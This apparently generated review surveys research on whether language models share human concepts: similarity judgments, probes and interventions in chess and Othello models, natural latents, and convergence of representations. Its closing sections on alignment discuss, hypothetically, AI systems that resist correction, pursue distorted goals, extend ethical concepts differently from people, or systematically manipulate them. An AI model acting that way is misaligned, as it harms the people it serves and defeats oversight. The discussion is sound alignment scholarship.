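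The researchers also predicted how people rate things on scales, such as animals by speed or size. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of 52 scales, and the median correlation was 0.82. So text alone can teach a model a lot about how things resemble and differ from one another, including physical properties it has never observed.

The largest gaps were in color, followed by texture and shape. Again, people had judged photographs while the model had only descriptions. Brain scans of people looking at the pictures fit the same pattern, since vectors based on people's choices explained some activity in early visual areas that the model's vectors did not.

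### Which models agree most with people

These models differ in size, design and training, so it is hard to tell from a few of them what brings a model's concepts closer to people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) examined this in image classifiers, using odd-one-out judgments, and found that the training data and objective mattered much more than size or design. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) similarly studied 77 openly available language models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*.

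They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. From the answers, they built a map of the objects in 30 dimensions. They then shifted, rotated and resized it to fit the human map as closely as possible, much as one might line up two plans of a town drawn at different scales. This is called Procrustes analysis, and its score is

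R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total squared spread of the human map)

The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Larger models fitted better on average, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and score, but once the researchers accounted for the models' other properties, size was no longer a significant predictor, while the width of a model's layers still was. Training on images didn't help, and after the same adjustments it was associated with a slightly worse fit, though the study included few such models.

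Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's concepts closer to people's, but the tuning may only make the model better at answering the question. A model trained only to continue text might respond to "Which item is most similar?" with another question, or pick an answer almost at random, and its map would then be poor whatever its concepts were like. Two other findings support this explanation. Scores on a test of following instructions correlated at 0.68 with agreement, and the Llama model in the reverse-dictionary study had vectors with a fairly humanlike structure without instruction tuning.

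General ability doesn't guarantee agreement either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026) fitted the human map less well than some open models that scored much lower on a broad reasoning test. Even FastText did well, although it had been far behind Llama in the reverse-dictionary study. A method that gets the broad layout right may do well on a map of 128 varied objects and still fail on individual choices.

### Smell, touch and movement

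A map of similarities doesn't show which features people and models base their judgments on. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined the features directly by comparing four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings that more than 4,000 people had given in two earlier projects. Seven of the scales covered general properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and the other five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a hand or foot.

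The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | General properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

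GPT-4 agreed with individual people about vision, touch and use of the hands slightly more than those people agreed with one another. As with the tomato question, a model can do this just by giving typical answers.

The models might still have combined the features as people do, so the researchers also used representational similarity analysis to compare words on several features at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when looks and taste are counted too. The researchers made a vector for each word from its ratings on the general, sensory or movement scales, then compared the distances between a model's vectors with the distances between each individual person's. OpenAI's models matched people best on general properties, slightly less well on the senses and much less well on movement. Google's models matched people much less well on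 the senses and movement than on general properties, with no significant difference between the senses and movement.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were largest on scales closely related to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. How closely a scale related to vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in those gains, and 26 percent of the variation in the gains from PaLM to Gemini. Learning from images would produce this pattern, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways that their makers have not fully disclosed.

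This seems to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that image training didn't help. Both findings could be right, because a model could improve on visual features without changing its overall arrangement of everyday objects, which depends heavily on what kind of thing each object is.

The instructions also affect what the ratings mean. The prompt about excitement, for instance, asked models how arousing "human beings think each word is". A good score on such a question shows that the model can predict people's ratings, which is closer to modeling people's concepts than to sharing them.

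Research on people born blind offers a useful comparison, but the findings are mixed. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which blind people's concepts of color resembled those of sighted people, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which their knowledge of color differed markedly. People born blind still have other senses, as Helen Keller did, so the comparison can't show what a learner with no senses would be missing.

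### What comes to mind

The ratings show how a model answers when someone names a feature, but not whether that feature would otherwise affect its answers. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with abstract concepts such as art and justice. Art may remind a person of a colorful painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert.

Researchers asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to list whatever a word brought to mind, as people had done in two earlier experiments. For the first experiment, the models listed four things for each of 293 words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They then calculated how each category's share of the answers varied from word to word, and how well this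 variation matched people's.

Comparing the kinds of experience given for each concept is stricter than comparing totals across concepts. Suppose people mostly gave sights and sounds for "art" and feelings for "guilt". A model that did the reverse would have the same totals but would attach each kind of experience to the wrong concept.

In the first experiment, the best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model's correlation was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Models gave many more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings much less. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though different companies had built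 them.

Another language model sorted most of these answers, but when human coders did so for three of the models, the correlations changed by only about 0.01 on average. Translation may have widened the gap in the first experiment, because the words and human data came from a German study and the researchers used English versions of the words. The human ceiling of 0.97 is also hard to reach, because it measures agreement between two groups of people, whose individual quirks average out, whereas each model answered ten times. One person answering ten times would probably fall short of it too, because she would keep returning to her own associations. But the models closely resembled one another, which suggests that individual quirks were not the main problem.

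Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, color or social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers conclude that models can recognize these aspects of a concept when asked about them but don't bring them up as people do.

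They expect the gap to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting text, because such training encourages word associations. Chatbot training might also contribute. Developers reward informative answers, and a synonym may seem more informative than a mention of a tight feeling in the stomach. Comparing the same models before and after chatbot training would help separate the two explanations.

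### How the question changes the result

The listing and rating tests used different words as well as different tasks, so the words might explain some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.76. But Xu, Peng and colleagues found no overall tendency for models to agree with people more on concrete words than on abstract ones, so the task is the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts stay more consistent across tasks than models' concepts do. The tasks included listing the features of 30 everyday concepts and judging which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.

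Similarity judgments can also differ between words and pictures. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that people's similarity ratings for the names of objects correlated at 0.73 with distances based on other people's judgments of photographs. GPT-4o's ratings of names correlated with its own ratings of images at only 0.48 for one set of pictures and 0.53 for another. People seem to use largely the same concept of a banjo whether they read the word or see the instrument, while GPT-4o was less consistent between the two.

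*Aligned Machine* (2026) tested models that turn both pictures and text into vectors. The models matched people's judgments most often when comparing two pictures, less often when comparing a picture with a text, and least often when comparing two texts. This order was the same for every model, but the test used only 100 comparisons of pictures and 100 of texts, so each rate could be off by about ten percentage points.

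How closely a model appears to match people can also depend heavily on whether researchers ask it questions or read its vectors. Du and colleagues did both with Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, using 48 objects. The similarities between objects in its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, and those in its vectors at 0.42. However, they took the vectors from the part of the model that processes images. The lower figure therefore leaves out the later layers, which contributed to the answers by combining the image with what the model has learned from language.

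A typical language model has dozens of layers, and there is no accepted theory of which ones hold its concepts. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one will get a higher score than one who always uses the last layer, even with the same model. Partly to avoid this choice, Studdiford and colleagues asked their models questions instead, but the results then depend on how well the model follows instructions.

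### Equal scores from different structures

For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the similarities from the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.51, and those from its vectors at 0.49. The two sets of similarities correlated with each other at only 0.55, so the two methods had found noticeably different structures in the same model. Their correlations with people alone would not have shown this difference.

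*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of brain activity. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields from one person's brain while that person told eight stories in Mandarin, and then from the brains of 22 people while they listened to the stories. Twenty other people and five models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, movement, emotion, how social something is, and animacy (roughly, whether something is alive and can act).

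The researchers used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. The models' ratings worked about as well as people's, and both worked better than random ratings. The models' and people's ratings were also about equally good at predicting how well each listener understood the stories. From these results alone, one might conclude that the models had captured the meanings that the speaker and listeners shared.

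But the dimensions related to one another differently in people's ratings and the models' ratings. Representational similarity analysis can compare dimensions as well as objects, by measuring how similarly each pair of dimensions applies across the words. Space stood out most from the other dimensions in people's ratings, while animacy stood out most in the models' ratings. The patterns of brain activity that the ratings predicted also differed. GPT-4.1's pattern across brain regions was not significantly distinguishable from the one based on human ratings, but the difference became significant once the researchers included timing.

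Two sets of ratings can predict the same activity in different ways because the dimensions overlap. A word such as "mother" is likely to rate highly on animacy, emotion and social life, so if a model rates its emotion too low, the other two ratings can compensate. This works as long as the dimensions are correlated, as they often are in stories. It would fail for "funeral", which is highly emotional but doesn't name a living thing.

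The models differed most from people in animacy, emotion and social life. The newer and probably larger models came closer to people overall, though the study had only five models and ranked them by outside estimates of their size. Emotion was an exception, because GPT-4.1's ratings overlapped no more with people's in the brain activity they predicted than GPT-3.5's did. This overlap was also lowest for emotion.

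## Whether models form human concepts internally

A model can give the same answers as people but organize its concepts differently, so some researchers look for concepts in the vectors the model computes while producing an answer. Such a vector may contain a thousand or more numbers, none of which is labeled.

### Finding a concept in a list of numbers

The usual tool is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess-playing model represents knight outposts, which are advanced squares where no enemy pawn can attack a knight. The researcher runs positions with and without an outpost through the model, records the vector x that one layer produces for each, and trains the probe to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe, the simplest kind, estimates

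P(outpost) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, and b is a constant. Training sets both. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the further a position's vector lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the position containing an outpost.

A probe for a linguistic concept can score well by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score is evidence of memorization, not of the model's concepts.

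Probes can find only the concepts that researchers chose and labeled in advance. To search without labels, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's vectors from a small number of features. They then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. Many features are harder to name because they respond to several unrelated things, a problem that Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) mention in *Concept frustration*.

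A concept also might not lie along a single direction. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, therefore grouped the vectors of nine models into clusters of any shape. Typically, only about 45 percent of tokens fell into a cluster. Another language model labeled the clusters and classified 45 percent of them in a Llama model and 53 percent in a Qwen model as purely grammatical. A search without labels may therefore find groupings very different from concepts like "bird" and "bridge".

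None of these methods reveals whether the model uses what the researcher has found. To test that, the researcher has to intervene by changing the vector and observing what the model does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did this with the model trained on records of Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square, then changed the vector to

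x′ = x + α × w

where w is the probe's direction for, say, "this disc is mine", and α sets the size of the push. A model that works out legal moves from this part of its vector should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the change, its predictions contained 2.72 errors on average when checked against the altered board. With it, they contained 0.10.

### Information that a model has but does not use

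Other interventions have had much less effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines a model that processes nested brackets, where the most recently opened bracket has to close first. Probes of its vectors could recover the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and which bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected the model's performance, but blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. The model had therefore formed a representation of depth that it did not need for the task.

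A probe's weights don't reveal which information affects the model's behavior either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment on a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then removed some of them from the model. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe seldom changed the model's behavior. Removing features chosen by both their alignment and how active they were changed it 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a related finding that, in two families of models, the circuits that encoded a concept were separate from those that generated the text.

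A removal that has no effect is not conclusive, however, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere in another form. Changes that have the predicted effect, like those to the Othello model, are stronger evidence.

### Human concepts in a chess model

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six human concepts in a chess model with 270 million parameters. Unlike most chess programs, the model doesn't search through possible continuations, but it plays standard chess at grandmaster level. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on positions that experts had labeled, and applied them at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the model's 18.

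In the early layers, the best probe detected most concepts with 80 to 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. If half the positions contain the concept, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces so that memorized openings are useless. Strong players labeled 240 of these positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the best kind of probe after training on standard positions. This kind is linear and uses as few of the vector's numbers as possible.

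| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 percent. Across all 18 combinations of probe and concept in their results, it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages about 7.6.

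They conclude that the model relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding. The model's play supports this, since it falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. But the drop in accuracy could also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions may learn to recognize whatever usually accompanies an outpost, such as a familiar arrangement of pawns. It would then do worse when those clues disappear, even if the model still represents outposts the same way. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions avoid this problem. They were often even less accurate, but they had only 240 positions to learn from.

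### Alien concepts or a different encoding

Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline in deeper layers as a drift toward alien representations, but earlier work on the Othello model is a reason for caution. In the original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes did poorly at identifying whether each square was black, white or empty, and only more complex probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes got about 75 percent of squares right. When the probes instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose above 99 percent. The model had encoded the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", which are also human concepts.

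The chess model's deeper layers may likewise encode outposts in a form the probes were not designed to detect. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a neural network probe, which can learn more complex patterns, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But it was generally the least accurate of the three kinds of probe, even where the linear probes did well. It may have had too little data, since it took in about 80,000 numbers for each position and had at most 1,500 standard positions to learn from.

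The model might also discard a concept after using it. Its last layers produce a move, and they may not need to represent an outpost once it has helped determine that move. A person who has decided where to put a knight may also have stopped thinking about the reason.

An intervention could help distinguish these explanations. If strengthening the outpost direction in layer 5 made the model more likely to put a knight on the outpost square, the model would be using something close to the human concept, even if no probe could find the concept in layer 15. If nothing changed, the high accuracy in early layers might mean only that outposts are easy to detect from a description of the board. The study reports only probe results, so both explanations remain possible.

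### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

Probes usually test one concept at a time, but how a concept relates to others matters too. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares the relations a model has learned with a hierarchy that people have written down, such as one in which roses and tulips are flowers and flowers are plants. It uses the model's outputs as a stand-in for its internal representations, on the assumption that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar.

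Suppose two image classifiers process a photograph of a red rose, and each assigns a 50 percent probability to "rose". The first assigns the other 50 percent to "tulip", and the second assigns it to "lobster". The method adds up the probabilities of everything under each heading in the hierarchy, so the total for "flower" is 100 percent for the first model and only 50 percent for the second. Only the first model's uncertainty fits the hierarchy, because it is between two kinds of flower.

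Boggust and colleagues summarize many such cases with three measures. Abstraction match is how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up the hierarchy, concept co-confusion is how often the model confuses two particular concepts, and subgraph preference is which parts of the hierarchy it favors. When they tested an image classifier with 100 categories, most of its mistakes did not fit the hierarchy. The model often grouped things by visual features such as color rather than by biology or use, as the hierarchy did.

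Color is a human concept too, and a florist might well sort flowers by it. A poor match therefore shows that the model departs from one official way of sorting things, not that it sorts them in a way no person would. The hierarchy can also have errors. Four medical experts used the method to check the labels in a hospital dataset against the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some of the discrepancies they found came from known problems in the classification, and the organization has since fixed some of those problems.

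### When people lack the concept

Parisini and colleagues have a way to look for gaps in people's concepts. They compare known concepts, which people have labeled, with features that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. Two known concepts, r and l, and an unlabeled feature, j, exhibit what they call concept frustration if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

Z_rl is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unlabeled feature. Each value lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that one of the pair tends to rise as the other falls. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the model's prediction, especially in borderline cases.

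Their example is a traveler who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole takes her further from the other, so the two distances have a negative similarity. If she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both poles at once, so depth has a negative similarity with each distance. The product of those two negative similarities is positive, but the similarity between the distances themselves is negative. Because these signs differ, the three concepts are frustrated. The traveler can't make sense of this until she learns that the Earth is round.

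The researchers trained models to judge from a signal whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. They ran 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, and their frustration score was significantly higher for the round world. A version of the score based on ordinary vector similarity did not distinguish the two.

Frustration is a hint that a concept is missing, but it doesn't prove a contradiction, since three quantities can all be negatively related to one another, as the shares of a fixed budget are. Still, the traveler example suggests that people may be able to learn a feature that looks alien, because a traveler who has the concept of depth can understand a model that uses it.

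### Natural abstractions

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth supports, many human concepts summarize the world in ways that very different minds would also find useful. On this view, a powerful AI system's internal concepts should mostly be translatable into human ones. If human concepts were arbitrary, a machine would have little reason to form the same ones unless it learned them from people.

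Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version of this. They consider two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between them differently. Each explanation uses a latent, something inferred rather than directly observed, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever explanation he uses.

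Suppose a coin has an unknown bias Λ, its probability of landing heads. Someone flips it 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second batches of 1,000 flips. The bias meets the two conditions for a natural latent.

Mediation means that the latent fully explains the connection between the two parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time learns nothing about the second batch from seeing the first.

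Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains after seeing either part, H, must be no more than some small amount ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

A batch of 1,000 flips usually reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so two people who each saw a different batch would reach nearly the same estimate.

Other summaries of the flips meet only one of the conditions.

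| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether heads or tails is more common | No | Approximately |
| The complete record of the first batch | Yes | No |

Knowing only that heads is more common does not explain why, when one batch of coin flips has 950 heads, the other has about 950 too. A complete record of the first batch meets the mediation condition because it leaves nothing more to learn from that batch, but nobody could reconstruct that record from the second batch.

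If Alice's latent meets both conditions, it can be worked out from any latent of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. Bob's explanation must contain everything the two batches have in common. This includes the bias, since it can be read from either batch. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee, because Bob could always use the complete record of one batch as his explanation.

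If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. For example, if every bias is equally likely at first, seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first, where one bit would be complete uncertainty. The uncertainty is small because the two batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is very close to one half. Given the 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines which was more common in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

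In Quine's rabbit example, the theorem does not determine whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", but each meaning can be worked out from the other, so it makes little practical difference which one the speaker has in mind.

The guarantee is only that Bob's mind contains the information. His mind may not keep it in a separate variable or use it, just as the bracket model kept track of depth without using it. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system with limited capacity to represent natural latents explicitly, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that captures what the parts share, but this is an intuition and not part of the proof. Natural latents do not exist for every pair of things. Coins, dice and gases have them, but it is much less clear that "honesty" is one.

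### Do different networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects. Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. They acknowledge that representations may never become identical when the kinds of data carry different information; touch, for example, conveys shape but not color.

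To test the idea, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k nearest items according to each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common:

s_i = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbors of item i in models A and B, where k was 10. If the models share two of the ten nearest neighbors of a picture of a lighthouse, the picture's score is 0.2. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models.

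Several groups have since examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the models' vectors are unrelated. Larger models can have longer vectors, which produce more similarity by chance, and more layers, which give more pairs from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions to measure how high a score chance could produce, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbors. They conclude that models' representations match in which things are close to each other but not in the distances between them.

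Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that vision and language models agree only roughly on which items are nearest neighbors. With 1,024 items, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a car may be the only other car available. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall wasn't just a result of having more items to choose from. Longer captions improved agreement only up to a point. More capable language models tended to agree more closely with vision models, but this trend leveled off for recent models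 when the researchers measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how demanding the tests are. Two models can agree on neighbors while disagreeing on distances, but not the reverse. They also found that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can remove a real trend, because it applies to the best match among all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity in overall structure still rose with the size of the language model. They say at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from looking at ten neighbors in a much larger collection, which tests finer distinctions.

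*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models converge on patterns of relations between items even where exact distances do not converge. Part of the evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so this test mostly repeats the test of whether models agree on each item's single nearest neighbor. Whether models are converging on the same overall structure remains open, though their agreement on broad categories is better established.

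Similar vectors do not imply similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The models scored 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, but only 0.274 in the layers after that. Except in mathematics, they were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those most of them got right. A bigger problem for the measure is that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' design and not from what they learn about the world.

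Agreement between models is also only indirect evidence about people. Models can resemble one another more than they resemble people, as they did when they listed associations for abstract words. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models from photographs that people chose to take, so both could pick up human concepts even if nothing in nature favored those concepts. A system such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would better test the natural abstraction hypothesis because it has no human examples to copy.

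### Alien ontologies

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to use concepts very different from people's, and has written that an AI system's way of thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale." In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth argues that their disagreement on this point explains most of their other disagreements. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 percent and says that, if it were right, a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable.

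The table sets out what Wentworth expects in each case. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.

| Aim | If most human concepts translate | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a system to do what people mean | Possible, because it can represent what they mean | Fails, because it cannot represent what they mean reliably |
| Making a system corrigible | Possible | Possible only if corrigibility is an unusually natural concept |
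| Giving a system the goal of keeping people alive | The goal can be about people | The system may replace people with something else that fits its own concept of a human |
| Reading a system's concepts from its internals | Could be reliable | Finds rough correlations that fail in new situations |

These are extreme cases, and a human concept might instead have a translation so long and complicated that developers would need great precision to get it into a system's goals. Even in the favorable case, the aims in the table are only possible, and developers would still have to achieve them.

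Yudkowsky replied below the post with a more limited claim. He would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. A system that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective, so the concepts that matter most for alignment would be among the least likely to match. He also doubts that current training methods could point a system at a chosen goal even if it had the right concept, and suspects this is the larger disagreement. Wentworth doesn't expect current training methods to do that reliably either.

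Another commenter objected that human values may be reflective for people but are part of the environment for a machine that has to predict them. Someone who wants to forecast what shoppers will buy needs to know what they find appealing, whether or not she shares their tastes. This seems right for systems that interact with people a lot, and it supports the idea that they will model human values, but not that they will adopt them.

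The existing tests mostly concern things in the environment, where Yudkowsky also expects some agreement, so agreement about which pictures show cars is weak evidence against his view. The differences in later layers are closer to what he predicts. Human chess concepts became harder to read nearer the model's choice of move, and the language models that Usama and Chang studied diverged most in the layers after a decision. Both findings could also come from a change in encoding. A more direct test would look for a reflective concept, such as "easy to understand", in a system that chooses actions, then alter that concept and check whether the system's choices change as a person's would.

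## Extending a concept to new cases

Suppose a model and a group of people agree about whether each of 1,000 statements is honest, and then they encounter 20 statements of an unfamiliar kind. All 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to sort the new statements into honest and dishonest are consistent with the first 1,000 answers. Most would be arbitrary, and a learner that favors simple rules would ignore them. But more than one simple rule often fits, as the ARC puzzles showed.

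Two reasonable concepts of honesty can classify nearly everything people say to one another in the same way. Under the first, a speaker is honest if she isn't trying to make anyone believe something false. Under the second, she is honest if she doesn't expect her words to make anyone believe something false. The table applies both concepts to someone selling a used car.

| What the seller does | First concept (intention) | Second concept (expectation) |
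|---|---|---|
| Tells the buyer that the car has been in a crash | Honest | Honest |
| Denies the crash | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Repeats a wrong mileage figure in good faith | Honest | Honest |
| Praises the new paint so that the buyer won't ask about a crash | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Gives the clearest true answer, expecting the buyer to misunderstand part of it | Honest | Dishonest |

The last case seldom comes up between people, because a seller who notices a misunderstanding can usually explain again. But an AI system that could predict what each buyer would believe after every possible answer might face it constantly. The first concept would let the system give the clearest answer it could find, and the second would require it to keep quiet. Examples from ordinary car sales would not reveal which concept the system had learned. People might not know which concept they themselves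 hold, since they have rarely had to choose between the two.

### How people extend their concepts

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems will have to decide how concepts apply in many new cases, and that doing so is a kind of philosophy. Philosophers often propose a general account of a concept and test it on unusual examples. On one account, knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago has a justified true belief, but most philosophers deny that this person knows the time. Philosophers can change the account or overrule the intuition, and they keep adjusting both until the two fit together, which is called reflective equilibrium. The process can also change judgments about familiar cases, as when someone who thought it was fine to eat meat comes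 to think it is wrong.

Carlsmith thinks there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may disagree about this even if they start with the same values, because they may refine those values differently. They can still want an AI system to refine their values as they would, even if they can't describe how they do it. Teaching a system to do this might therefore be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any rational being would probably reach the same answers.

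Carlsmith distinguishes being able to extend concepts as people would on reflection from being disposed to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability, since they will be better than people at most things, including philosophy. A system could then predict how people would sort the 20 new statements and still sort them differently. This is a version of the problem that understanding doesn't by itself produce motivation. It is especially hard to detect here because the system might behave well in every familiar case, and people might not recognize a wrong answer in an unfamiliar one.

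Developers can check a forecast against what happens, but they cannot test by experiment whether someone has extended an ethical concept correctly. They can find out what most people come to believe, but, as Carlsmith notes, this does not show those people are right.

### Manipulation

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an emotional speech does. People have managed without a precise concept of manipulation because nobody can predict exactly how others will respond. Advanced AI systems may be far better at predicting and controlling people's responses than parents are with their children or advertisers with their customers. Carlsmith thinks that if such systems systematically manipulated people, the result would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

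A system built to avoid manipulating people couldn't always ask them what counts as manipulation. The interaction might involve a million bots and a data structure too complex for any person to follow, or there might not be time to ask. Asking could also raise the same problem. Suppose a system can predict that a patient will agree to an operation on hearing that 90 percent of patients survive it, but refuse on hearing that 10 percent die. The system could ask the patient which description is fairer, but if the answer also depends on how that question is worded, the system's choice of words has already influenced the result.

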